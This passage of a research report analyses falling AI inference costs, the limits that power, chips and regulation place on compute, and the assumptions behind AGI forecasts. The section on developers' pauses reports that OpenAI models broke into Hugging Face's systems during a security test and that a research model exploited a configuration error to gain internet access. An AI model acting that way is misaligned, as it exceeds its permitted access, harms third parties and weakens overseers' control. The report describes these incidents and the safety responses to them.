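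The most dramatic figures are often token prices. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from $20 to $0.07 between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. *Burning the Bridge* cautions that the price of having an agent carry out a task can differ.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower fall in token prices from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices and used 4,605 benchmark scores to place the models on one scale of capability. Individual models' token prices fell by only 7% per year, while the price at equal capability fell by about 40% per year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average market price rose slightly, so the whole decline at equal capability came from new models that were more capable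 at a similar price. Half of that decline came in two months of 2025, and there was no further decline in the first seven months of 2026.

The estimate depends heavily on the benchmarks. Six of the nine main benchmarks that Zhu could check showed patterns consistent with test questions having leaked into training data. Without those six, the central estimates were between 29% and 32% a year. Zhu also gave every model equal weight, regardless of how many people used it. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, the price at equal capability fell about sevenfold over a year when each model counted equally, and about 21-fold when popular models counted for more. Both figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that the 40% may understate how fast prices fell for the models people chose.

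### The same score for less money

The price of a token leaves out how many tokens a model needs, which is what changes most with inference scaling. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by archived prices from the cheapest provider. They kept the models that no earlier one had beaten on both cost and score, and fitted

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · *t*,

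where logit(score) is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer and *t* is the time in years. β₂ is the yearly change in cost at a constant score. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −2.3 means that the cost falls tenfold a year.

From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a practice version of the AIME (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks that is the closest of the three to paid work, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but it rests on 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

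Epoch AI arrived at a similar rate in February 2026, very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Its comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath gives about fivefold. Epoch AI says this is because developers distil large models into smaller ones and train models to reason more concisely, engineers find ways to produce each token with less computation, and newer chips do more calculations per dollar.

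Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI with Luke Emberson, has since raised the estimate to a 13-fold fall in price per year, or 47% per quarter. The report tracks the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In one of its examples, cited in Tabarrok (2026), *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna in mid-2026.

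Zhu could not confirm that the price of a completed task had declined. All twelve of Zhu's intervals for the decline included zero, and Zhu withdrew the per-task result of an earlier version of the paper. But this is weak evidence against Roodman, because Zhu had token counts from only one measurement, in the summer of 2026, and had to assume that each model had always used that many. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that Roodman and Emberson had found to be the cheapest at some level.

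A more serious problem with extending these rates to real work is that they all come from benchmarks. Small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work, so the price of equally good work outside the tests may fall more slowly. The price also isn't the same as the cost of the computation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Roodman and Emberson suggest that a new ability may at first carry a scarcity premium, which competition then removes.

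Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these effects by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can run, so sellers can't easily charge a large margin. After adjusting for falling chip prices, they estimated that better algorithms, which here include better training data and distillation, cut the cost by about a factor of three each year.

The price of reaching a given score also falls more slowly over time. In Roodman and Emberson's data, it falls about 66% per quarter when the score is first reached and 32% per quarter two years later, which is about 75-fold and fivefold per year. A forecast that applies the average of 13-fold per year throughout will therefore underestimate the decline in the first year and overestimate it in the third.

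### The best score for more money

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible because record scores take far more inference. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much, the record becomes ten times as expensive.

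The range is wide because few models hold a record, only seven in the series for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. A question that costs $10 today would cost $270 in three years at the low end and about $58,000 at the high end, so these figures cannot be used to forecast what frontier performance will cost.

Some past progress went together with higher spending. Among the models that offered the best value on GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a right answer rose by 1.30 a year. At constant cost they rose by only 0.68, so about half of the improvement went with rising cost. On the AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the records advanced only 12% to 14% faster than performance at constant cost. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL may have helped more on those tests without directly raising the cost of inference. Their data stop in November 2025, before most of today's leading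 models were released.

### What subscribers would pay

The cost of inference recurs with every question. Ord therefore argued in October 2025 that users would have to pay a hundred times as much per question to cover a hundredfold increase in inference, and that most would not.

Ord's main example was the ordinary subscriber, who paid about $1 a day. If a developer needed a thousandfold increase in inference to match one GPT-sized step, the same use would cost $1,000 a day. Ord thought many people would pay at most about $10 a day in the near future, or $3,650 a year, which is more than they spend on their phone and computer. He could imagine $30 a day, roughly the cost of owning a car, but only if people also used AI much more. Higher prices could therefore pay for about a tenfold increase in inference. After that, he expected inference per question to grow only as fast as efficiency improved,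 which he estimated at half an order of magnitude a year.

At that rate, the remaining factor of 100 would take four years. If the cost of the improved performance fell 13-fold a year instead, it would take less than two years. Ord's argument is therefore strong against a sudden thousandfold increase for everyone but much weaker against one spread over several years.

Developers can also charge different customers different prices. OpenAI had already introduced a subscription at ten times the usual price when Ord spoke to 80,000 Hours. Whether such tiers can fund further scaling depends on how many people move up. Suppose a million people pay $20 a month, which brings in $20 million. If a fifth of them would pay $200, that tier brings in $40 million, and if a fifth of those would pay $2,000, the top tier brings in $80 million. But if only one in twenty moves up each time, the two higher tiers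 bring in $10 million and $5 million. Ord did not claim to know which case was closer to the truth. He was sceptical that businesses would pay 100 or 1,000 times as much for a somewhat more intelligent system, though he thought it more plausible in fields such as programming.

### Compared with a person's wages

Kokotajlo replied that willingness to pay should rise easily. When RL lets a model work productively for longer, it can take on longer and more complex tasks, which are worth more to the buyer. On this view, the right benchmark for the price of inference is what a person would charge for the same work, not the price of a chatbot subscription. Kokotajlo expected, based on an analysis he made in 2022, that inference would get more expensive but remain cheaper than paying a person.

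The best available data support him, at least for software. In the LessWrong analysis of METR's tasks, successful runs cost about 3% of a person's pay. Ord has also looked at how the cost of running agents on METR's tasks changed as the agents' time horizons grew. Epoch AI objects that he included only models that were state of the art at release, so his analysis cannot show how much cheaper the same ability later became.

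A low running cost does not settle the matter, because agents fail and someone has to check their work. Let *h* be what a person charges for a task, *c* the cost of an agent's attempt, *v* the cost of checking it and *p* the agent's chance of success. If a person redoes the failures, trying the agent first costs

*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*) · *h*

on average. This beats hiring the person straight away when *c* + *v* is less than *p* · *h*.

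In this example, a person would do a task for $1,000, and an agent succeeds at it half the time for $30, or 3% of the person's price. Checking the agent's work costs $100. The table shows the effect of giving the agent more compute, assuming Ord's pattern, in which each tenfold increase quadruples the odds of success.

| Cost of the agent's attempt | Chance of success | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
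| No agent | – | $1,000 |
| $30 | 50% | $630 |
| $300 | 80% | $600 |
| $3,000 | 94% | about $3,160 |

The first tenfold increase saves the buyer $30, and the second wipes out the benefit of using an agent. So even if agents cost only 3% of a person's wages, buyers of ordinary work have a reason to pay for about one more tenfold increase. After that, they need cheaper or better models. The limit is higher where mistakes are very expensive or where no person can do the job. Epoch AI's runs on the Erdős problems cost about $44,000 per problem solved, including the failures and some repeated successes, and there was no human price to compare it with.

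The comparison also assumes that an agent's cost grows no faster than the length of the task. AISI's token counts suggest that it does grow faster, since a week's task takes about a thousand times as many tokens as an hour's but only about 40 times as many working hours. The agent's cost relative to a person's would therefore rise about 25-fold, for example from 3% of the person's wages to 75%. The LessWrong analysis found no such rise across generations of models, so better training seems to have offset it so far.

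For much other work, an agent's price hardly matters yet because agents don't do the work well enough. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### A $50,000 task two years later

Epoch AI gives an example of how quickly a high initial price might stop mattering. The task is to build a web interface that lets visitors change a complex economic model's assumptions and see the results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* uses this task to test whether AI could replace one of its researchers, and counts it as done only if the researcher would want to use the result. Suppose the first AI that can do this perfectly needs $50,000 of inference. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it will be $5,000 after one year and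 $500 after two.

The result is sensitive to the rate. The table also shows how long it would take the agent to match a developer who charges $5,000, an illustrative figure.

| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | Time to reach $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $3,850 | $296 | 11 months |
| 10-fold | $5,000 | $500 | 1 year |
| 5-fold | $10,000 | $2,000 | 1.4 years |
| 3-fold | $16,700 | $5,600 | 2.1 years |
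| 1.7-fold | $29,400 | $17,300 | 4.3 years |

The first row uses Roodman's average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, illustrate it with a new car whose price drops from $50,000 to $296 in two years. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the threefold rate to better algorithms alone, and they found the 1.7-fold rate for the lowest range of GPQA Diamond scores.

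For this task, a price fall of between threefold and tenfold a year seems most reasonable. The task is new, which favours a fast fall, but it is also long and leaves room for many small mistakes, which cheap distilled models may be more likely to make. Even if the price falls only threefold a year, a starting price of ten times a person's fee would delay ordinary use by only about two years, while one of a thousand times the fee would delay it by more than six.

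These calculations assume that the price will keep falling. Ord warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that the fall must eventually stop, and that nobody knows where. The price might settle at a level still too high for almost all tasks until someone finds a very different method. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that the human brain uses far less energy than these models, so there should be a lot of room for improvement. Ord agreed, but thought that reaching that efficiency might take a breakthrough.

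### The first human-level systems

The price of human-level AI when it arrives determines how soon many people can use it. Ord considered a system as capable as one trained with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. He assumed that ten times the inference compute replaces ten times the training compute. If a developer reached that capability by scaling inference instead of training, each use would need about 10,000 times as much compute, and a system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. At Jones's rate, replacing ten times the training compute takes 15 times the inference compute, so the price would be about $50,000 an hour.

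At $10,000 an hour, $1 billion a year buys 100,000 hours, about as many as 50 people work in a year. At $100 an hour it buys the work of 5,000 people, and at $10 an hour, 50,000. If prices fell tenfold a year, they would drop from $10,000 to $100 in two years. If they fell threefold a year, it would take just over four. Ord expected each drop to bring in new groups of users, so such a system would spread gradually instead of transforming work on the day of its release.

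A high price would also give some warning, because researchers and governments could pay $10,000 an hour to study a system that might cost $10 an hour three years later. Ord suggested that even $1 million an hour could be worth paying for a six-hour demonstration at the United Nations. But spending more on an existing model would not necessarily show what its successors can do, since models tend to lose coherence over much longer chains of thought unless developers train them not to.

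Access would be unequal in the meantime. Ord was less worried about rich customers than about the company that built the system, or its government, using it privately with a million times the usual inference. Under OpenAI's definition, AGI could then exist while hardly anyone outside one organisation could use it. At $10,000 an hour, the organisation would have little reason to use it for ordinary research, because the $1 billion needed for the work of 50 researchers would hire far more than 50 people. It would pay that much mainly for work that people could not do, or could not do in time.

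## Power, chips and regulation as limits on speed

Premise 6 is that power supply, chip supply and the law allow enough compute for AGI. A company with plenty of money can still wait years for an electricity connection or a shipment of memory chips, and a government can ban it from building a data centre or selling a model. In 2026, developers also stopped some of their own training for safety reasons. How much these obstacles would delay AGI depends on how long each one lasts and how much worse models perform with less compute.

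### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. It projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of world demand, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 puts the 2030 figure at 1,000 TWh and attributes about 75% of the increase to AI facilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

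The world can generate 1% or 2% more electricity, but it is much harder to deliver a very large supply to one place within a year or two. The IEA tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres by satellite. Their combined capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts (GW) to about 17 GW in two years, and it should reach about 50 GW when they are complete. That is an average of about 540 megawatts per site, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor. Planned capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand that the local grids can support, and the IEA does not expect companies to build all of it.

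Power shortages take years to relieve. Renewable power projects generally take one to five years, and transmission lines can take three to five times as long, according to TechRadar's *IEA warns AI's $32 trillion infrastructure boom could strain power grids*. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) plots the delays for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines on a scale that runs to six years. IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report* notes that more than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide, including power plants, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a grid connection.

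Some operators plan to avoid the queue by generating their own power. By August 2026, companies in the United States had planned about 180 GW of gas plants for data centres, more than the 120 GW capacity of all the world's existing data centres. But gas turbines are arriving late, and Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) predicts that this will delay much of that capacity. It also describes new rules in several places that favour applicants who bring their own power or can vary their consumption. Long reasoning tasks could make consumption easier to vary, since a user who expects an answer the next day will hardly notice a two-hour slowdown at peak demand.

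The IEA's figures give a rough upper limit on how fast power for AI can grow. The agency expects another 120 GW of data centres by 2030, about 90 GW of it for AI. The 93 tracked sites now have 17 GW. If they were all the AI capacity there is, adding 90 GW would increase it about sixfold in four years, or 1.6-fold a year. Many other sites run AI, so the starting point is higher and the true growth rate lower. The tracked sites have recently been growing about threefold a year.

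Compute can grow faster than power because newer chips do more calculations per kilowatt-hour. If power grows 1.6-fold a year and efficiency, say, 1.3-fold, compute will roughly double each year. Epoch AI put the growth in compute at 2.6-fold for the year to late 2026. If the IEA's outlook is right, electricity will probably slow the growth of compute before 2030 but is unlikely to stop it.

### The Texas pause

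Politics can also delay a data centre's connection to the grid. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of the data centres applying to join the state's grid. The same day, ERCOT, the grid operator, paused its first group study of large power users and stopped giving data centres of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres.

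National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that Texas lifted only part of its freeze in November, despite reports that the freeze was over. The state's environmental agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* mentions one for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. But as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause, and a data centre with a building permit still needs a grid connection. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and the state's utility regulators planned to discuss them a week later.

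The freeze may also outlast the audit. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January. She promised during the campaign to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

Less computing capacity is at stake than the number of applications suggests. In August, ERCOT's queue held more than 1,800 requests totalling over 474 GW, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. About 90% of the requests came from data centres. When ERCOT sorted projects in September, it put 66 GW in its top tier and 128 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302 GW from the study. The chair of the utility commission had already said that much of the load would never come to Texas. Still, the top tier alone is larger than the 50 GW planned for the IEA's 93 AI sites, so a freeze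 lasting years would slow the growth of compute well beyond Texas.

### Spreading the work over many sites

A shortage of power at one site restricts a large training run more than inference. In pre-training, thousands of chips each process part of the text and calculate how the model's parameters should change, then have to combine these changes before the next step. For a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, a full set of changes is about two terabytes, and a run has many thousands of steps. Engineers can compress the changes or combine them less often, but a large run is still much easier to manage when the chips are close together and connected by very fast links.

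Inference requires far less communication between sites than training does, because a site with a copy of the model can answer a question without exchanging anything with other sites. A 10,000-token answer is only about 50 kilobytes of text. An operator that can't get 1 GW in one place can therefore run the same service from ten sites with 100 MW each. Forethought points out that the largest single sites had begun to need their own power plants. It adds that governments hoping to influence laboratories by offering quick approval for such plants would lose some of that leverage if inference became the main use of compute.

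Time, as well as power, limits long tasks. A single chain of thought uses only a small group of chips, because each token depends on the ones before it. At 100 tokens a second, writing a billion tokens takes 116 days. AISI estimates that an agent needs billions of tokens for a task that takes a person a week. The agent may read some of those tokens rather than write them, and reading is much faster. But finishing such a task in days would probably require many agents working in parallel, which only helps if the task divides well.

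RL training is easier to spread across distant sites than pre-training but harder than ordinary inference. Most of its compute goes into generating attempts, which each site can do independently, sending back only text and scores. The step that updates the model still works better on chips that are close together, and the training site then has to send the new parameters to all the others. Sending two terabytes of parameters over a connection of 100 gigabits a second takes under three minutes, which is a serious delay if each attempt lasts one minute but trivial if it lasts five hours. However, the model may change several times before a very long attempt finishes. It then learns from attempts by an older version of itself, which makes training less efficient.

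As laboratories train on longer tasks, a lack of power at any one site should therefore matter less to them.

### Chips and the money to buy them

Companies need chips wherever they build data centres. The IEA lists memory chips and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, among the main bottlenecks, and expects both to last for several years. Memory is particularly important for long reasoning because a model stores data about every token in its context window. A longer chain of thought therefore uses more memory, so the same chip can serve fewer users at once.

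Despite the shortage, the number of servers designed for AI has risen 18-fold since 2020. Five technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026, according to Capacity's *AI data centres could triple electricity consumption by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That would be over $700 billion, mostly for data centres. More money can finance new chip factories, but it cannot increase the supply of chips until those factories open.

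The spending could also fall. The IEA says the pace of construction will be sensitive to what investors expect to earn from AI. Asianet Newsable reported that by late November 2026, one fund of AI infrastructure companies had lost over 43% of its value that year. If investors withdrew for a few years, the companies would order fewer chips and power plants, which could restrict compute more than the turbine shortage does.

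Export controls affect who gets chips more than how many are made. TSMC and Samsung reportedly suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers in November because of new US rules. This can slow Chinese laboratories while leaving more chips for their competitors. Ord expects these controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI as inference becomes more important, because many more companies can supply compute for inference than for a large training run.

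### What a training threshold leaves out

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that may pose a "systemic risk", which it generally identifies by whether their training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. This threshold doesn't count inference for users, so a developer could stay below it and make up for the weaker training with more inference.

Forethought gives a rule of thumb for how far this could go:

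effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference.

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is at a tenth of the threshold. With 10,000 times the usual inference, it would perform about as well as a model trained with nearly 10²⁷ operations (the exponent is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), well above the threshold. It would need only about 27 times the usual inference to match a model at the threshold.

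The rule assumes the weaker model can use all this compute, but many models stop improving much earlier. The gap also hardly helps the leading developers, whose models are already far over the threshold. By Ord's estimate, Grok 4's later training alone took about 10²⁶ operations. The more realistic concern is that someone with a smaller model could use a great deal of inference compute on a few dangerous tasks.

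Ord suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for models trained in long reasoning. Counting inference compute towards the threshold would be awkward, because the same model would be above it for one user and below it for another. EU law already has two partial remedies. The code of practice for advanced models requires developers to consider inference compute when they assess risks, and the AI Office can classify a model as a systemic risk for its capabilities, even if its training compute was low.

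### Laws that could stop a model

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the providers of general-purpose models and to require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Of the powers in AI laws, these come closest to a means of slowing deployment. But as Ord notes, the EU's oversight begins only when a developer puts a model on the European market. A laboratory could train a much stronger model and use it for its own research without coming under that oversight.

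California's SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute and a test based on the developer's revenue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also centres on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Preparing these documents takes time, and a developer may delay a model if the documents reveal a problem. Neither these laws nor the EU's requires a developer to get permission before training a model. The audit in Texas probably delayed more AI computing capacity in 2026 than any of these laws did.

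In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter laws that would let regulators block releases, training runs or internal uses that pose an unacceptable risk. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he also wants laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A 90-day wait would limit a laboratory to about four such generations a year, even if training took no time. This would do little to slow today's pace but could greatly slow an AI that was quickly building its own successors.

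Amodei prefers thresholds based on a model's abilities over caps on compute. Ability thresholds would close the gap in the EU's threshold only if testers gave the model enough inference compute, so the law or the regulator would have to specify how much.

### The developers' own pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI tightened its controls and announced in August that it had stopped some training. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped again. Training restarted on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay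 in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company says no incident prompted the training delay.

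| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold when OpenAI announced the two-week pause |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September; still held back in mid-November |
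| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Still in effect on 30 November |

OpenAI's two general pauses in RL training add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year. The series continued after GPT-6.1 Astra was held back, and Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The pauses delayed each company, but so far they have been short compared with the years it takes to build a transmission line.

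The permanent changes may matter more. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. The models can no longer practise on real websites, so OpenAI has to build imitations if it wants them to learn that kind of work. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work being monitored. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its safety requirements slow its releases.

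Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He wants the industry to slow down but considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Unlike an electricity shortage, a voluntary pause can end whenever the developer chooses, and competition gives the developer a reason to end it.

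### How much a shortage of power would cost

Suppose compute would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, close to its recent rate, but a power shortage cuts this to 1.25-fold. After three years, compute would have grown 15.6-fold without the shortage and 1.95-fold with it, an eightfold difference.

Even in a severe power shortage, with no new electricity, compute would grow 25% a year if chips did 25% more calculations per kilowatt-hour each year and operators kept replacing old ones.

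If the odds of success rise fourfold with each tenfold increase in compute per task, as in Ord's pattern, having 8 times less compute lowers them by a factor of

4^(log₁₀ 8) ≈ 3.5.

The table applies this to a task that a model completes half the time today. It assumes that the number of tasks stays the same and that all the new compute goes to longer thinking.

| Yearly growth of compute | Compute per task after three years | Chance of success |
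|---|---|---|
| None | 1 time today's | 50% |
| 1.25 times | 1.95 times | 60% |
| 2.5 times | 15.6 times | 84% |
| 5 times | 125 times | 95% |

Halving the growth rate lowers the chance of success from 84% to 60%. Doubling it to 5 times a year takes 8 times as much compute but raises the chance only to 95%. Because returns are logarithmic, losing most of the compute reduces the odds by only a modest factor, and building far more data centres than planned brings only a modest gain.

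OpenAI's monitoring has very little effect by this measure. If it makes each task 20% more expensive and the budget stays the same, a 50% chance of success falls to about 47%. A six-week delay has an even smaller effect, equivalent to about 10% less compute when compute is growing 2.5-fold a year.

The loss would be larger if the shortage also affected training. In Ord's reading of the o1 charts, ten times the RL compute doubles the odds of success, so an eighth as much would lower them by a further factor of about 1.9. But a laboratory could give the most valuable eighth of its tasks their full compute and drop the rest, rather than spread the shortage equally. A shortage of power would then reduce how much work AI does long before it limited what AI can do on one important problem.

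Logarithmic returns do not shorten the delay in reaching a given level of performance. At 1.25 times a year, compute takes about 12 years to grow 15.6 times, so the model would reach 84% nine years late if nothing else improved. But algorithms improve too. If they made compute three times as effective each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, progress that would have taken 3 years would take about 4.6, a delay of 19 months. The actual delay would probably be longer, because a compute shortage would also slow the experiments researchers run to find better algorithms.

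## The assumptions behind a forecast

To get a date for AGI from a curve of test scores against compute, a forecaster has to assume how the curve continues beyond the measured range, how fast compute per task will grow, and which scores on which tests would amount to general ability. The forecaster also has to avoid counting one source of progress twice. People who accept the same measurements can forecast dates for AGI more than twenty years apart because they make different assumptions.

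### A toy forecast

Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times as much effective inference compute per task as models use today. *Effective* compute counts better algorithms as well as more calculations, so a model that gets the same result with a tenth of the computation has ten times the effective compute. If *M* is the required increase and *g* is the growth in orders of magnitude a year, the wait in years is

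log₁₀(*M*) / *g*.

| Required increase | Half an order of magnitude a year | One a year | One and a half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 years | 2 years | 1.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 6 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 times | 8 years | 4 years | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 12 years | 6 years | 4 years |

The slowest rate is Ord's estimate of how fast inference becomes more efficient. The middle rate is slightly slower than the fall in prices that Roodman found. The fastest rate would also require buyers to spend about three times as much per task each year.

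Nobody has measured whether AGI would take 1,000 times the compute. One way to arrive at that figure is from Ord's pattern, in which ten times the compute quadruples the odds of success. At that rate, 1,000 times the compute multiplies the odds by 64, which raises a 50% chance of success to 98.5%. The figure would be about right if AGI meant doing reliably what models now do half the time.

But Ord found the pattern in tests such as competition mathematics, usually over a hundredfold range of compute. Suppose the curve is half as steep beyond the compute used in training, so that each order of magnitude only doubles the odds. The same improvement then takes a million times the compute, and at one order of magnitude a year, the wait grows from three years to six. If the curve levels off at 90%, the formula gives no date, and only a better model would help.

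### Counting the same gain twice

The growth rate should include each source of growth once, and RL is the easiest to count twice. For example, if the price of scoring 50% on a test falls tenfold in a year because tokens cost half as much and a model with more RL needs a fifth as many, that tenfold fall already includes the gain from RL.

A forecaster who multiplies the tenfold fall in price by a fivefold gain from RL gets a 50-fold improvement, or 1.7 orders of magnitude a year instead of one. That shortens the toy forecast from three years to 1.8, but it counts the gain from RL twice. A forecaster could make the same mistake with Roodman's 13-fold annual fall in price, because better models already account for much of it.

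Forecasters can safely combine growth in spending with the fall in price, since a buyer who spends twice as much at the same prices gets twice as much. Using growth in total computing capacity instead can count some gains twice, because part of that growth comes from chips that do more calculations per dollar, which the fall in price also includes.

RL can also let a model reach a score that earlier models could not reach at any inference budget. Price trends leave out this gain because there is no earlier price for that score. A forecaster can count the gain separately, but needs evidence that the earlier model's score had levelled off and would not have kept rising with a larger budget.

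### Growth from a small base

A method that starts very small can grow much faster than the total budget for a few years. In the following example, each year a laboratory's training compute grows 2.5-fold and its RL compute grows tenfold.

| Year | Total training compute | RL compute | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1 | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| 2 | 625 | 100 | 16% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 1,000 | 64% |
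| 4 | 3,906 | 10,000 | impossible |

If scores rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in RL compute, they rise in a straight line for three years. In year 4, RL compute can grow at most 3.9-fold, even if the laboratory stops pre-training altogether. After that it can grow only 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, and annual progress from RL is 60% lower than in the first three years. A forecaster could not predict this slowdown from the first three years of scores without knowing RL's share of the budget, which laboratories rarely publish.

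Spending on inference has a similar limit. If an agent's work costs 3% of what a person would charge, spending can rise about 33-fold, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, before the agent costs as much as the person.

In 2026 Ord thought RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and that laboratories could afford roughly another tenfold after that. He therefore expected only a little slowing in 2026 and an appreciable slowdown from 2027, so the steady progress of 2026 doesn't refute him. He also pointed out that a benchmark that ignores cost may not show that laboratories are paying more and more for each gain.

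The counterargument is that RL itself took off just as pre-training was slowing down. Another method could start from a small base in 2027 and keep overall progress on trend. Anyone who extends the recent trend for many years assumes that new methods will keep arriving as older ones slow down.

### METR's time horizons

The extrapolation that forecasters use most measures tasks by how long they take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

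chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that every task of that length is a coin flip. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

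METR (2026) updated the series in January, increasing the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The trend now depends heavily on the starting point chosen.

| Start of the period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row combines new measurements with old ones for models from before 2023. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon has to double about five times to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would happen in early 2027 with the shortest doubling time, in September 2027 with the middle one, and in mid-2028 with the longest.

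Changing the tasks changed the trend, even though most of the models stayed the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) fixed an error in its statistical model, which lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. At the fastest growth rate, horizons increase enough to offset that reduction in about a month.

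The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, which probably explains some of the fast growth since 2024, but it doesn't explain all of it. The horizon doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, nine months later. This compares only two models, but both were already past the easier range.

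### The ceiling of the task suite

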